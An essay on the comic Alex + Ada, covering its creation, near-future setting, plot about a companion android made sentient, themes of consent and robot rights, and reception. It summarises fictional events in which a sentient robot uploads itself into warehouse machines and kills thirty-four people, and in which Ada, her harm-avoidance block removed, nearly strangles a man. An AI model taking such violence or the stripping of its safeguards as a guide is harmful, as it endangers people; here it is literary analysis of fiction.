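# Alex + Ada, the comic about a companion android made sentient

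## How the comic was made and the world it imagines

*Alex + Ada* is a fifteen-issue science-fiction romance by the American comics creators Jonathan Luna and Sarah Vaughn. Image Comics published it between November 2013 and June 2015. It is set in a near-future America where the most expensive androids can pass for people. Alex Wahl's grandmother gives him, a lonely office worker, one of these androids for his birthday, and he names her Ada. She can talk and obey, but she has no wishes or opinions. Alex pays a hacker to make her sentient, which in the comic means self-aware, with thoughts, feelings and wishes of her own. The two then fall in love, although making her sentient was a crime and their country destroys sentient machines.

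### From a dinner pitch to fifteen issues

Luna had become known for three series he created with his brother Joshua: *Ultra*, *Girls* and *The Sword*. Six straight years of work left him exhausted, and he stopped making comics when *The Sword* ended. He painted, took photographs, and in 2012 published *Star Bright and the Looking Glass*, an illustrated fairy tale in prose. Vaughn, an old friend, proofread it. The book made him miss telling a story panel by panel. By then he and Joshua had agreed to work separately, so he needed another writer.

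Early in 2013, Luna invited Vaughn to dinner. She told the blog of the hard-drive company Seagate that he said he wanted to do another comic and wanted her to work on it. He had been thinking about an android story for a couple of years. Vaughn had written and drawn romance comics when she was young, but her credit at the time was *Sparkshooter*, a webcomic she drew but didn't write. On the new comic, she would write and Luna would draw.

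Jonathan Luna's pitch was that a young man falls in love with a female android. The politics came mostly from Sarah Vaughn. In Graphic Policy's *We Talk Alex + Ada with Jonathan Luna and Sarah Vaughn* (2015), an interview on the eve of the last issue, Luna credited her with the theme of prejudice. Vaughn explained that they needed Ada to be sentient, and wanted sentience to be something people had achieved rather than something that happened by magic. She did not believe the world would then welcome a new group of beings with their own desires. In another interview, SKTCHD's *Luna and Vaughn Talk the Star Crossed Lovers of Alex + Ada* (June 2015), she explained that Ada had to be sentient because they wanted a healthy relationship between a human and an android, and an android that is not sentient cannot return anyone's attachment. So the ban on sentient machines, which drives most of the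 plot, grew out of their wish to make the relationship mutual.

Work began in January 2013. The two spent three or four months talking through the world and the plot before Luna started drawing around April. They outlined the whole story at the start as twelve issues, and later extended it to fifteen to give it a proper ending.

It is a little unclear how tightly Luna and Vaughn planned the comic, because they described the planning differently at different times. In December 2013 Vaughn told the website Multiversity that everything in the book was a conscious choice. The Salzburg scholar Oppolzer quotes the remark in *A man wants flesh and blood, not rubber and metal* and thinks a close reading supports it. His best example is the first page of each of the three collected volumes. Alex wakes up alone on the first, Ada wakes into consciousness on the second, and the two wake up together on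 the third. But by June 2015 Vaughn was telling SKTCHD that some of the connections readers admired had emerged during the work, and that she and Luna had dropped a few points they had planned. The later account seems nearer the truth. They had settled the ending, but not much of the story leading to it. Oppolzer's three pages open issues 1, 6 and 11, which suits a story of fifteen issues better than one of twelve, so at least their placing was probably decided after the first outline.

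Luna and Vaughn shared the writing unevenly, and both were open about this. Luna wrote the first draft of issue 1, and they rewrote it together. After that he had pages to draw, so Vaughn wrote the first drafts. Luna suggested changes to each one, Vaughn revised it, and they repeated the process, mostly in Google Docs. The credits of the collected edition, as the Finnish library catalogue records them in Finna's *Alex + Ada*, fit this account. Vaughn is credited with story and script, and Luna with story, the script of the first issue, "script assists" on the other fourteen, illustrations, lettering and design. Vaughn thought nobody could tell who had written what in the finished scripts. The comic was also the first that Luna drew entirely on a computer, and critics later argued over how plain it looked.

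The first issue went on sale on 6 November 2013. A second printing followed on 11 December, the same day as issue 2, and new issues came out roughly every six weeks after that. Oppolzer dates the last one to 17 June 2015. Some listings give 18 June, but reviews collected in Comic Book Roundup's *Alex + Ada #15* are dated 17 June. Image collected the series in three paperbacks of five issues each, on 16 July 2014, 4 March 2015 and 12 August 2015, and in a single oversized hardcover on 16 November 2016, though Simon & Schuster's page gives 22 November for the hardcover. There has been no sequel. Luna told Graphic Policy that he did not expect to see the characters again, and he and Vaughn went on to a fantasy series, which Smash Pages' *Luna + Vaughn build an 'Eternal Empire' at Image* (2017) announced for May of that year.

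### A quiet near future

The comic never gives a year. Luna told Comic Vine in December 2013 that naming one would only date the book once that year arrived. The setting is also calmer than in most stories about thinking machines. Vaughn told Reese (2014), who interviewed the pair for the magazine *Complex*, that a story with a quiet tone needed "a quiet world", one with plenty of problems and some tragedies but still a functioning society. The dangers in *Alex + Ada* come from a neighbour, a friend with a grudge and a police officer, and nobody has to save humanity.

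People rely on a company called Prime Inc. for much of daily life, and its logo and reach reminded more than one reviewer of Google. Its main service, Prime Wave, requires a brain implant, which Alex has. He can control the devices in his house by thought. He can also make phone calls without speaking, because Prime Wave turns his thoughts into a copy of his voice for the other person to hear. Small blue lights show at his temples while he is connected. The implant also gives him access to Prime Space, a virtual version of the internet that users walk around in, where he later finds Degrees of Freedom, a hidden forum for sentient androids and their human supporters. Alex's friend Jacob refuses to have an implant, and Luna told Comic Vine that he was not sure he would get one himself.

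Oppolzer points out that the implant makes Alex a cyborg by any definition, even before he meets an android. That seems right. People in this world are used to machines in their homes and bodies, but they are frightened by a machine that wants something.

Robots come in many grades. The cheaper ones include household helpers such as Otto, a flying Tanaka B-3 that brings Alex his coffee in the morning. Luna invented and named Otto, and drew him with a few lines on his casing that can look like a smile or a frown. Some androids have a human shape but a metal shell. The Tanaka X5 is the top grade and costs "point-eight million", or $800,000. It has warm, realistic skin, eats ordinary food for energy, bleeds purple, and does not sweat. It can also have sex, which most characters assume is why people buy it. The owner turns it on and off by holding a switch in its earlobe.

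When an X5 is dressed and powered on, very little shows that it is a machine. The reliable sign is a tattoo of the manufacturer's logo on the underside of the right wrist, which identifies the android as somebody's property. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, covering the mark is illegal, and an android who has it removed keeps a distinctive scar.

Even in ordinary conversation, people can be unsure who is human. The reviewer for INDY Week pointed to a small scene in which Alex, on the phone to customer service, wonders aloud whether the operator is human. The man says he is, but Alex has no way to check.

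### The massacre and the block

The plot depends on events before the first page, which the comic explains through news broadcasts and conversations over its first four issues.

A company called Nexaware built the first sentient artificial intelligence. Its competitor, Prime Inc., also had sentient software, called Prime Intelligence. Then a sentient robot named P-O11 uploaded its consciousness into a hundred warehouse robots, which attacked the people working beside them. Thirty-four people died. The comic offers no clear motive. News outlets call the attack the Nexaware massacre. AIPT's *Is It Good?* (2013), a review of the first issue, notes that the story opens exactly a year later, with the public waiting for the next attack.

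The government responded with the A.I. Restrictions Act, a federal law that bans sentient machines, so Prime Inc. could no longer legally sell its product. The company kept the Prime Intelligence software rather than replacing it with something simpler, but blocked the part that made sentience possible. This blocked version runs every X5, including Ada.

Alex has been looking for ways to make Ada seem more human. In issue 4, Levi, a moderator at Degrees of Freedom, tells him that she already has the ability but it is blocked. Someone with the right skills can remove the block, which the characters call unlocking. According to Comic Bastards' review, *Alex + Ada #4*, Levi explains that the procedure is dangerous, costly and illegal.

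Oppolzer observes that the law protects a blocked X5 well because it is valuable property, but an unlocked one is contraband that the government hunts down and destroys. An android is therefore safest while it isn't sentient and can't care about its safety. Anyone who unlocks one for its own good commits a crime and puts the android in danger.

The public's fear of sentient machines has a real cause. Luna and Vaughn base the ban on a massacre that left thirty-four dead, rather than on plain bigotry, so a reader can think the law cruel and still see why people voted for it. But the massacre does not show that a different sentient machine, in a different body, would behave like P-O11, and the Act is based on the assumption that it would.

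The block raises a harder question, on which the two creators never agreed. If only a piece of code keeps Prime Intelligence from being sentient, is an X5 with that code already sentient, or does it become so only once someone lifts the block? Vaughn described this to Graphic Policy as an argument between "sentient" and "sentient-capable." Luna said it was one of the few big things on which they differed, and that the debate made him think of abortion. Some of their arguments about robots went on so long that they had to take breaks. Vaughn said she was firm in her opinion, but neither told the interviewer which side they took. Luna thought their job was to ask the question, not to answer it.

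Some likeable people in the story are much guiltier if a locked X5 is already a person, because everybody who owns one is then keeping a person switched off. If an X5 becomes a person only when somebody unlocks it, its owner has an elaborate appliance until then.

### The characters

Luna told SKTCHD that he and Vaughn gave Alex a circle of friends on purpose. They wanted a man who could talk to women and did not need an android, so that his love for Ada would not look like desperation. They also wanted the friends to stand for the range of opinion in the wider world, and Ada's arrival to strengthen some friendships and weaken others. The main figures are these:

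- Alex Wahl is an office worker whose fiancée, Claire, left him seven months before the story begins. *Wahl* is German for "choice". Sources disagree about his age: Oppolzer has him turning 27 in the first issue, TV Tropes 28.
- Ada is his Tanaka X5. Her serial number, X5-0034-56-ADA-726, contains the name he gives her.
- Katherine, Alex's rich and cheerfully indiscreet grandmother, buys Ada for him because she is tired of seeing him unhappy.
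- Daniel is Katherine's own X5, whom she bought as a companion after her husband died. She never unlocks him.
- Franklin, a sentient X5 and a hacker, carries out the unlocking of Ada.
- Teji lost a leg in a military operation, and a robot carried him back to his unit before a rocket destroyed it. He has been grateful to it ever since.
- Emily, Teji's partner, is startled by Ada at first and then becomes her steadiest human friend after Alex.
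- Jacob works with Alex and comes to believe that Ada is waiting for her chance to kill them all.
- Isabel is in love with Alex, has never told him, and sees in Ada a rival who will not age or put on weight.

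## Ada's unlocking and the question of consent (issues 1 to 10)

Alex never asks for an android. In a call on his birthday, Katherine tells him how happy she is with Daniel, but Alex finds the idea of a synthetic girlfriend "weird". He comes home from a surprise party to find a box with Ada inside. On the cover of issue 1, the packaging around her head looks like a bridal veil. Luna told Graphic Policy that he and Vaughn intended the suggestion of marriage, but only as a symbol.

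When Alex switches Ada on, she explains her rules. She won't harm people, animals or property. She won't put herself in danger unless it is to protect him or he orders her to, and only he can give her orders. He is attracted to her, but Oppolzer notes that he locks his bedroom door on the first night and wakes in a fright the next morning.

Alex's fear soon gives way to discomfort, because Ada has no preferences. Stoddard, in *Robots, rights & moral panics*, an essay for the Libertarian Futurist Society, notes that Ada says she is happy to do whatever Alex enjoys, laughs when he laughs, and thanks him for ordering her to feed herself. In issue 2 he calls the manufacturer to have her removed. He switches her off in her box and the company's staff take her away, but on the next page she is back in his house.

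The comic has no narration or thought balloons, so readers have to work out why Alex changed his mind. A review on the website Comic POW! (2015) attributes it to guilt, because Alex could not bear the company shutting Ada off and resetting her. If so, he already half believes that Ada is someone who can be wronged.

Alex tries to teach Ada to behave more like a person and looks into add-ons that might help. Isabel tells him it is like getting a girlfriend and a baby at once. A news report about Tera, a sentient android killed by a concert crowd, prompts him to look for other people who think about these things, and he finds Degrees of Freedom.

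### Why the locked Ada cannot say yes

Alex could have sex with Ada at any time in these first issues but doesn't because, according to TV Tropes, he knows she would only be following his orders. Even her offer of a kiss makes him uncomfortable.

Alex's instinct is sound, because a yes means something only if the person could have said no, and Ada cannot refuse her owner. He can learn from her agreement how Prime Inc. set her up, but not what she wants. In *All Robot Love Stories Are Conversations About Consent*, a general essay on robot romances in film and fiction, Asher-Perrin (2018) asks whether a robot can consent and whether its programming makes it likely to. While Ada is locked, her programming guarantees that she will agree, so her agreement does not count as consent.

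Stoddard takes this further by turning to Aristotle, who defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature. Stoddard thinks that is false of human beings but apparently true of locked androids, who lack any inner capacity for liberty. Owning one would then take nothing from it. But it is questionable whether Ada is obedient by nature, because her obedience comes from a block that Prime Inc. put in her software. On the other hand, she has run with the block since she was first switched on, and nobody took away a will that she once had.

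Katherine doesn't share Alex's scruples. She sleeps with Daniel and mentions it in nearly every conversation. She is also fond of him, and in *Waking Up*, Hanover (2016) calls the relationship loving as well as lusty. But Daniel cannot refuse her, just as Ada cannot refuse Alex. All About Romance's *Alex + Ada by Jonathan Luna and Sarah Vaughn* describes Katherine as standing for people who tolerate violations of others' rights because doing so is so comfortable.

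Vaughn was gentler, telling Graphic Policy that the judgment was "layered". She said Alex is put off by his grandmother Katherine's android, Daniel, and then finds himself in a similar position, but he unlocks Ada, while Katherine never unlocks Daniel. Katherine does, however, arrange for Daniel to become sentient after her death, a scene All About Romance compared to the way masters often freed their slaves.

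Katherine's caution about unlocking Daniel has some merit, because he would be illegal if he were sentient, but she also gains the most from keeping him as he is. Alex's restraint is better, but limited. By not sleeping with Ada, he avoids exploiting consent that means nothing, but she still can't tell him what she would prefer.

### Two sunsets

In issue 4, Alex asks Franklin to unlock Ada. He wants her to experience life and form her own opinions, even if she decides she doesn't want to be around him.

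Three pages after that request, Alex asks Ada about the sunset, and she has no response. Near the end of issue 5, after the unlocking, Luna repeats the four-panel sequence, but this time Ada says the sunset is beautiful. The interviewer from SKTCHD named the paired scenes as one of his favourite things in the book.

The effect depends on decompression, a slow style of comics storytelling that spends many panels on a small action or a change of expression. Luna keeps the layout the same, so the reader notices that only Ada has changed. *Alex + Ada by Jonathan Luna and Sarah Vaughn*, a review at Smart Bitches, Trashy Books, says it is easy to tell when she is sentient, even in panels where she stands still and says nothing.

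This works very well as a way of showing readers a mind, but it is weaker as proof of one. An android's behaviour can mislead in both directions. A programmer could presumably have made a locked X5 praise every sunset, and after the unlocking Ada has to pretend in front of strangers that she is an ordinary machine. The second scene is persuasive because Ada has an opinion that nobody gave her.

### The awakening, and whether Alex had the right

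Between the two sunsets, Franklin removes the block, and Ada opens her eyes on the last page of issue 4. According to Comic Bastards' *Alex + Ada #5*, she is furious with Alex and hits him in the face, laughs hysterically, cries, and then withdraws completely. Franklin explains that some androids never come out of this last state, called "post-hack isolation".

A newly sentient android relives the memories of its whole existence, this time with emotions. Comic POW! points out that this makes the owner's earlier treatment of the android matter more. Alex was polite to Ada and left her alone, so those are the memories she relives.

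Nobody asked Ada whether she wanted to be unlocked. She would have said yes, because she agreed to everything, and she could not give a real answer until after it was done. She shared the risks with Alex. She might never have recovered, and the government will destroy her if it finds out. Multiversity's reviewer, in a review of issue 4 collected by Comic Book Roundup, thought that Alex was a good person acting for the right reasons but had a feeling that it might not turn out well.

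The best defence of Alex is that leaving Ada locked would also have been a decision made without her, and only unlocking her could give her a say afterwards. Doctors reason in a similar way about an unconscious patient, doing what they think the patient would want and asking as soon as the patient wakes. Ada is similarly given a choice once she comes round. She can go home with Alex or leave with Franklin to live among other sentient androids, and she chooses to go home with Alex.

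The gap in this defence is that Ada can approve of the unlocking only because she survived it. The androids who never came out of isolation can't say whether the risk was worth taking, so those who can approve are a biased sample. Alex risked somebody else's mind, and it is hard to see how he could have avoided that except by leaving her as she was.

In a scene that Hanover counts among the best in the series, Franklin asks Alex whether he is doing something for Ada because it is right or because it makes him look like a good guy. The question is fair because Alex is drawn to Ada from the first night but can't accept her as she is, so he gains a great deal if she becomes sentient and likes him. Oppolzer likewise says that Alex has to free Ada before she can be acceptable as a love interest.

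Alex's mixed motives don't make the unlocking wrong, since people often do right by others partly for their own sake. But his good faith then depends on how he behaves when Ada wants something inconvenient. Comic Book Yeti (2018) raises a related complaint, that Ada gets agency only after a man frees her mind. Hanover replies that Alex triggers her sentience but has no control over her decisions afterward. This answers only part of the complaint, because Alex still decides whether she can make decisions at all.

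### Was she somebody before?

How one judges all this depends on whether an android that could be sentient already counts as a person, a question on which Luna and Vaughn disagreed. Vaughn told Graphic Policy that she enjoyed the argument because she could imagine people in the future having the same one about current events. A later reader, Greenhalgh (2025), in *Alex + Ada, Volume 1*, found the idea of a mind waiting to be unlocked less appealing because of generative AI.

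If a locked X5 is already a person, Alex is rescuing someone shut away when he unlocks Ada, and it hardly matters that he doesn't have her permission.

If Ada becomes a person only when she is unlocked, Alex has created somebody. Luna suggested something similar when he told SKTCHD that Ada was "in a sense, a newborn". No parent can ask a child's permission to be born, so Ada's lack of consent would be normal. But a parent who knowingly brings a child into a country that kills such children is open to blame. The comparison also makes the romance awkward, because it casts Alex as Ada's parent. Isabel unknowingly points to this problem when she jokes about the girlfriend and the baby.

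The comic has evidence for both views. Ada reacts to her memories from before the unlocking as things that happened to her, which suggests one continuous person. But she also tells Alex that although she had come across sights and smells before, she had never seen or smelled them. Stoddard connects this with qualia, the philosophical term for the felt side of experience, such as the redness of red or the bitterness of coffee. If the locked Ada recorded smells without smelling them, probably nobody was there to suffer, and the feelings came later, when she replayed the memories. The second piece of evidence seems stronger because Ada herself describes what had been missing.

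That conclusion doesn't clear Katherine, because an owner can wrong a person who doesn't exist yet by creating the memories that person will have. Even if the locked Daniel feels nothing, the sentient Daniel will relive years of sex that he had no power to refuse.

### What Ada wants

Issue 6 is much happier. Alex cooks every kind of breakfast he can think of so that Ada can find out what she likes, and she eats nearly all of it. She dislikes oranges, one of the few foods Prime Inc. could not make compatible with its artificial taste buds. She picks a favourite colour, watches water boil, plays video games and smells Alex's dirty socks. She doesn't need to sleep, and one night she finds Otto powered down on a shelf and looks at the manufacturer's mark on her own wrist. In issue 7 she puts on a red dress she ordered for herself, which leaves Alex speechless.

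Ada is stuck indoors. She can go anywhere online, but she wants to be out in the real world. When she tries gardening in the back yard out of boredom, a neighbour realises what she is and runs away screaming. Alex comes home to find Ada sitting on the bathroom floor. Her only other company is the androids at Degrees of Freedom, who notice that she and Alex are attracted to each other before either of them does. In issue 8 they give her a lesson in reading body language.

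Later in that issue, Ada tells Alex she wants a relationship with him, but he refuses because he is afraid she has Stockholm syndrome. She was his birthday present, he chose her name, and she has never lived outside his house or been with anyone else. He says she has to find out "what else and who else is out there" before she can know what she wants.

AIPT thought the scene made both points of view understandable, and it does. Alex's worry is reasonable, and he holds to it even though he wants what Ada is offering. But he had her unlocked so that she could have opinions of her own, and he now dismisses the most important one she has expressed. He has also set a test she can't pass while she stays in the house, because any sign of love there could equally be a sign of dependence. One reader reviewing *Alex + Ada, Vol. 2* (2015) on Goodreads thought Ada suspected that Alex either didn't see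 her as a real person or didn't trust her to know her own mind.

The comparison with captivity is also only partly right. Alex doesn't threaten Ada, and she could have gone with Franklin in issue 5. The law keeps her indoors. Alex is therefore not her jailer, but the problem remains, because a person can become attached to her only protector as easily as to her captor.

Ada leaves. Her goodbye letter, quoted by Big Comic Page (2014), includes the line "I can love… and I can hurt." Issue 9 follows her among other sentient androids while Alex goes through his working day mechanically. She has said that she needs "more than four walls and a guardian", and for a short time she has it. But the FBI may stop anyone it suspects of being a sentient android, and according to We The Nerdy's *Alex + Ada #9 Review*, wearing a jacket in hot weather is enough to raise suspicion. A chase begins, and by issue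 10 Ada is dangerously low on energy. She takes refuge at Emily's house, where she admits that she is sentient.

Meanwhile, Claire wants to repair her relationship with Alex, but he turns her down. He then tells Ada that he loves her, and they sleep together for the first time.

Ada's departure answers part of Alex's objection. A person too dependent to think for herself would probably have stayed on whatever terms he offered, but Ada left. She had also told him she loved him before the FBI was chasing her, so fear of arrest can't explain the feeling. When they become a couple, she can refuse him, which she couldn't do before she was unlocked.

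Ada's return is much weaker evidence, because the police cut short her attempt at a free life before she could decide that she preferred Alex. She finds shelter with one of his friends, in a country where hardly anybody else could safely take her in. Luna and Vaughn test Alex's freedom to choose far better than Ada's. He has a human woman who wants him back and still chooses Ada, who makes her own choice while the FBI is looking for her.

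Her consent in issue 10 still seems real. People make binding choices under bad laws and with few options, and telling Ada she could love nobody until the government changed would be a strange way to respect her. But the story hurries her. Alex had told her that she needed time and other people before she could be sure, and she gets about one issue of each. CBR's *Alex + Ada #11* finds the romance a little forced by issue 11 and says it needed a slower build.

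## The crackdown, the trial and the winning of robot rights

The FBI is looking for Ada under a law whose effects Alex first sees in issue 3. In that issue, a crowd at a rock concert kills Tera, a sentient X5 who had gone there alone. According to INDY Week's *Alex + Ada No. 4*, Tera hurt herself moshing and bled purple, and the frightened people around her tore her apart.

Nobody faces a murder charge for Tera's death. Oppolzer calls it a matter for insurance companies at best, and quotes a bitter line from issue 4: "she goes in the trash and the humans walk."

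Even an insurance claim would be risky, because an owner who wanted $800,000 for a ruined X5 would have to explain why it was at a concert by itself. If he had unlocked it, he would be confessing to a crime. The law protects only locked androids as property, and that protection is far from perfect. Hanover notes that people in the background news reports destroy plenty of locked androids too.

In *Review 'Alex + Ada' #8*, Switzer asks whether the sentient androids are better off than the locked ones. Judged by safety alone, they clearly aren't, but a locked X5 would never have gone to the concert because it would not have wanted to hear the music.

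### Operation Avalanche

Ordinary people like Alex keep unlocking androids despite the A.I. Restrictions Act, and at the end of issue 7 Attorney General Juarez announces a crackdown called Operation Avalanche. He describes robots as servants, assistants and companions, tools meant to improve human lives and "not to have lives of their own." AIPT's *Alex + Ada #8* (2014) stresses how severely the operation will punish anyone caught making an android sentient. Alex and Ada are shocked and go back to Degrees of Freedom.

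The operation enforces an existing ban. Levi had warned Alex in issue 4 that unlocking was illegal, although The Slings and Arrows' review *Alex + Ada Volume 3* says the authorities outlawed it only after Ada was unlocked.

Juarez's argument is weak. A company's purpose in building something doesn't determine what it has become, and there would be no need to forbid robots to have lives if they couldn't have them. Oppolzer points out that Juarez admits sentient robots are living among the public, yet calls them "illegal technology". The thirty-four deaths at Nexaware give the government a much better argument, which works even if androids are people, since governments lock up dangerous people all the time. But governments normally have to show that the particular person is dangerous, and this one skips that step in Operation Avalanche.

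Oppolzer also thinks Juarez looks like a robot himself, because Luna repeats almost the same drawing of his face throughout the speech. It is a good joke if Luna meant it, but he may not have, since he reused drawings of other characters in the same way.

### Four friends, four attitudes

Alex's friends divide evenly over Ada, two for her and two against.

Teji despised military robots as mindless instruments of the government until one carried him to safety. In issue 10 he tries to explain his change of mind. He ends by saying that people have already made robots and made a place for them, and "All that's left is accepting them." His argument is about responsibility, so it doesn't depend on whether the robot that saved him was brave or following orders. Oppolzer compares the society Teji criticises to Victor Frankenstein, who refuses to take responsibility for his monster.

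Teji has a robotic leg. When the friends discuss how human Ada is in issue 3, Luna draws him sitting across from her with the leg in view. By issue 11 he is about to get a bionic one that looks real. He wants to hang the old leg on the wall, but Emily whispers to Ada that this will never happen, in a scene that Smart Bitches, Trashy Books enjoyed.

Emily seems to have no theory about robots, but she treats Ada as a guest and invites her to the party for Teji's new leg. She stands by Ada after learning that Ada is sentient, even though this puts Emily and Teji in danger.

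Isabel is angry with Emily for that invitation, and with Alex for bringing Ada, whom she considers only a "thing". Luna told SKTCHD that Isabel represents jealousy and the fear of being replaced. She also resents Ada as an ideal that no real woman can match. Isabel's fear is understandable, but it isn't much of a reason to ban sentience, since a locked Ada would have been legal and could have replaced her just as well.

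Jacob, who is afraid of another massacre, at first worries only that Alex is becoming obsessed. Then the police ask Ada and two other sentient androids for identification on the National Mall in Washington, according to PopMatters' *The Percussions and Repercussions of Falling in Love*. The three get away, but blurry video of them reaches the news, and Jacob recognises Ada.

### Jacob's attack

At the end of issue 11, Ada finds Jacob in Alex's house and Otto smashed on the floor. Jacob tells her that she is dangerous and waiting for the right moment to kill them all. Ada pretends to be an ordinary machine, which makes him angrier, and he hits her across the face. She falls, bleeding, and he goes on abusing her until she can't contain her anger. She knocks him down easily and chokes him almost to death before letting go.

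Luna gives the next four panels to Ada and Jacob sitting on the floor, recovering. According to Oppolzer, Ada is shocked by what she nearly did, and Jacob can't understand why she spared him. Ada then mends Otto instead of answering a call from Alex. Otto thanks her and says he is all better now. Oppolzer contrasts him with Ada, who is much harder to repair.

Supporters of the ban could cite this scene as evidence. One of the public's fears, according to TV Tropes, is that robots will become sentient and turn violent if they think people have mistreated them, which is roughly what happens here. When Alex first switched Ada on, she told him that she would not harm people. Unlocking her removed that safeguard, and she is much stronger than Jacob. She also used more force than she needed to, because he was already down when she choked him.

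However, Jacob had predicted that Ada would kill as soon as she had the chance. She had him by the throat with nobody else there, and she stopped. She also had an obvious motive for attacking him, while P-O11, the robot behind the massacre, apparently had none. A human woman could have called the police, but they would have destroyed Ada. The ban makes such violence more likely by taking away her peaceful means of defending herself.

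Of course, Ada's restraint can't show that other androids are safe, any more than P-O11's violence can show that they are dangerous.

The interviewer from SKTCHD was most upset about Otto, and asked whether Luna and Vaughn had deliberately made readers care about the robots while giving the people the more inhuman qualities. Vaughn said they had, but added that many of those "inhuman qualities" are quite human.

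### The flight, the trial and prison

Katherine dies in issue 12, after an illness she never names. In issue 13, as more people learn their secret, Alex and Ada go to Degrees of Freedom for advice, and the FBI breaks into the forum soon after they arrive. Alex and Ada escape from the house moments before the police storm it.

According to TV Tropes, which gives the fullest account, a bullet hits Ada while she and Alex are running from the police, and she shuts down. The authorities take her apart to look for proof that she was sentient. A court finds Alex guilty of several crimes and sentences him to twenty-five years. Jacob, who attacked Ada because he thought she was sentient, refuses to help the prosecution show that she was.

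The search is odd for the government, which now needs evidence that this robot had a life of its own. Juarez, who is on the government's side, had said that robots were not supposed to have one.

In the last issue, Isabel tells Alex that she loves him and that she reported him, and he immediately ends the friendship. She had never told him how she felt before, although Graphic Policy's review of the complete collection calls the informer a jilted ex-lover. Nobody had told Isabel that Ada was sentient, so her report must have been partly a guess. The SKTCHD interviewer had suspected Jacob, as many readers probably did.

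Alex goes to prison without giving anyone else away, and the comic covers his sentence in several pages. Vaughn told SKTCHD that she and Luna had considered "a ton of different ways" to reach the ending. They wanted time to pass slowly for Alex while the story moved quickly, and they wanted to show the consequences of what he and Ada had done. Sentient androids win legal rights during those years, but Alex still serves his full term.

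Alex must be in his early fifties when he is released. Katherine's money has paid his legal fees, and his friends have used it to maintain his house. Jacob isn't there to meet him. Levi is holding hands with Daniel, Katherine's android, and it is good to see Daniel with somebody he has apparently chosen.

### Ada's second awakening

An android friend named Zelda puts Ada back together, but Ada is not herself. Alex enters her neural network and finds that she hid her "self" in a protected part of it. He reconnects it to her operating system and she comes back. The SKTCHD interviewer saw the hiding as a sacrifice. Ada concealed her identity to protect Alex, although this imprisoned her, while he served his sentence without betraying anybody. Her concealment didn't save him from conviction, but it kept the best evidence of her sentience from the government.

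Alex again alters Ada's mind without being able to ask her first, but this time he has much better grounds. He knows she loved him and had wanted to live freely, and the danger that made her hide has passed.

The plotting of the scene is a little convenient, since investigators took Ada apart looking for her sentience and missed it, but Alex finds it as soon as he looks. Graphic Policy's review of the last issue complained that the story loses momentum when it gets into "virtual psychology" and leaves some of the technical side of Ada's emotions mysterious. Hanover was more forgiving and liked the imagery, including Ada's recurring dream of rowing a boat on a calm ocean.

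### How the androids win

After issue 12, Switzer wondered in a review (Comic Book Roundup, *Alex + Ada #12*) whether the couple would stay on the run forever or join an army of AIs and win recognition in court or on the steps of the White House. They do neither, and other people win the androids' rights while Alex is imprisoned and Ada's body is in pieces.

In the comic, a grassroots movement called Robot Rights wants to lift the restrictions on AI and make androids legal citizens. Hanover describes an "underground railroad" of unlocking that eventually forces society to accept "non-human persons". On this reading, people like Franklin create so many sentient androids that the ban cannot be sustained. That is plausible, but it leaves out the politics. Comic Book Roundup quotes seven critics' reviews of the last issue, and in the quoted passages they discuss the romance and the social change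 but mention no court case, vote or law that brought the change about.

A reader on the book site Hardcover thought this was a lame solution, with the heroes in jail for twenty-five years "until someone else fixed all the problems". The objection is a good one, because the story spends fourteen issues making the law the main obstacle and then removes it in the background. Luna and Vaughn have a reply, though. In an interview quoted by Oppolzer, Vaughn said they didn't want Alex and Ada to save the world, only to show two people trying to live simple lives in it. Most people who live through a civil-rights struggle don't lead it, and some of them spend it in prison. Still, the comic explains very little about how a frightened country comes to accept robot rights.

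Others found the ending rushed. A commenter at Smart Bitches, Trashy Books suspected that the creators had expected a longer run than they got, but they had made the series longer than they first planned. Critics disagree about the pace. SnapPow's reviewer complained of "a huge chunk of slow narrative" in the same issue. *A review by speculativebecky* found the issue rushed but thought the long stretches of time worked better than the short ones. The Slings and Arrows, which disliked most of the series, called the last chapter fine and welcomed how it compressed time.

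The political change needed more room than Alex's time in prison did. The prison years go by quickly, but it is easy to feel what Alex loses in them, so they don't seem to me to be the problem.

### Civil rights and the case for the ban

PopMatters places *Alex + Ada* in a long line of comics about persecuted groups and compares it with *X-Men*, whose mutants have stood in for racial minorities and LGBT people. Its reviewer was especially moved by a short exchange in which Ada learns that androids can have their bodies altered if those bodies feel wrong to them. The exchange made the reviewer think of transgender readers.

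Vaughn told SKTCHD that the comic definitely had a real-world allegory, and that the movement in the last issue drew on both past and current events. But she added that robot rights "come with different sets of issues", and the story supports this. The Slings and Arrows doubted that the comic was commenting on prejudice at all, because it lacked the depth, but that is wrong about the creators' intentions.

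Prejudice against human minorities depends heavily on false beliefs about them, but the massacre in *Alex + Ada* really happened, and P-O11 carried it out in a hundred bodies at once, which no human could do. Androids are also products. If sentient X5s became citizens and could vote, Prime Inc. could manufacture voters. Somebody would have to decide who may make new androids and what the maker owes them. The civil-rights analogy is a good guide to how people treat those they fear, but it doesn't answer these questions.

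The ban makes most sense as an emergency halt on making sentient machines, since right after the massacre nobody could be sure that others wouldn't do the same. Destroying those that already exist and have hurt nobody is much harder to justify. The ban also fails to achieve its purpose, because people keep unlocking androids in secret, where no authority can check whether a newly sentient android is safe. A law against copying one mind into many machines would have dealt with what made P-O11 so deadly without threatening Ada.

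The comic's treatment of the two sides isn't entirely fair, though. Hanover observes that Luna and Vaughn keep the massacre so vague that it is hard to tell whether the public's fears are well founded. Readers only hear about the victims, but they get to know Ada over fifteen issues.

Smart Bitches, Trashy Books makes a related complaint that the more villainous characters are too one-sided. This is true of Juarez and the concert crowd, but less so of Jacob, who refuses to testify after Ada spares him, or of Isabel, who betrays Alex because she loves him. But Jacob's change of heart leaves the ban without its most committed defender among the main characters, and Isabel's reasons were never really about public safety. Luna and Vaughn gave Teji a personal reason to trust robots, and they needed to give someone on the other side an equally good reason to fear them.

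## Critics, scholars and the argument about gender, 2013 to 2026

*Alex + Ada* was a modest seller that most critics liked. Miller's *November 2013 Comic Book Sales to Comics Shops* estimates that North American comics shops ordered 14,992 copies of the first issue, ranking it 141st that month. Shops ordered more than eight times as many copies of *Batman*. Miller's *June 2015 Comic Book Sales to Comics Shops* gives 8,250 copies and 206th place for the last issue.

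Most comics lose readers as they go on, and the decline of *Alex + Ada* was ordinary. Image launched *Black Science* and *Manifest Destiny* in the same month, and all three series reached issue 15 in June 2015. By then *Manifest Destiny* had kept about 66% of its first-issue orders, *Alex + Ada* 55% and *Black Science* 44%. The estimates cover only copies sent to comics shops, and Miller warns that they don't measure a work's total reach.

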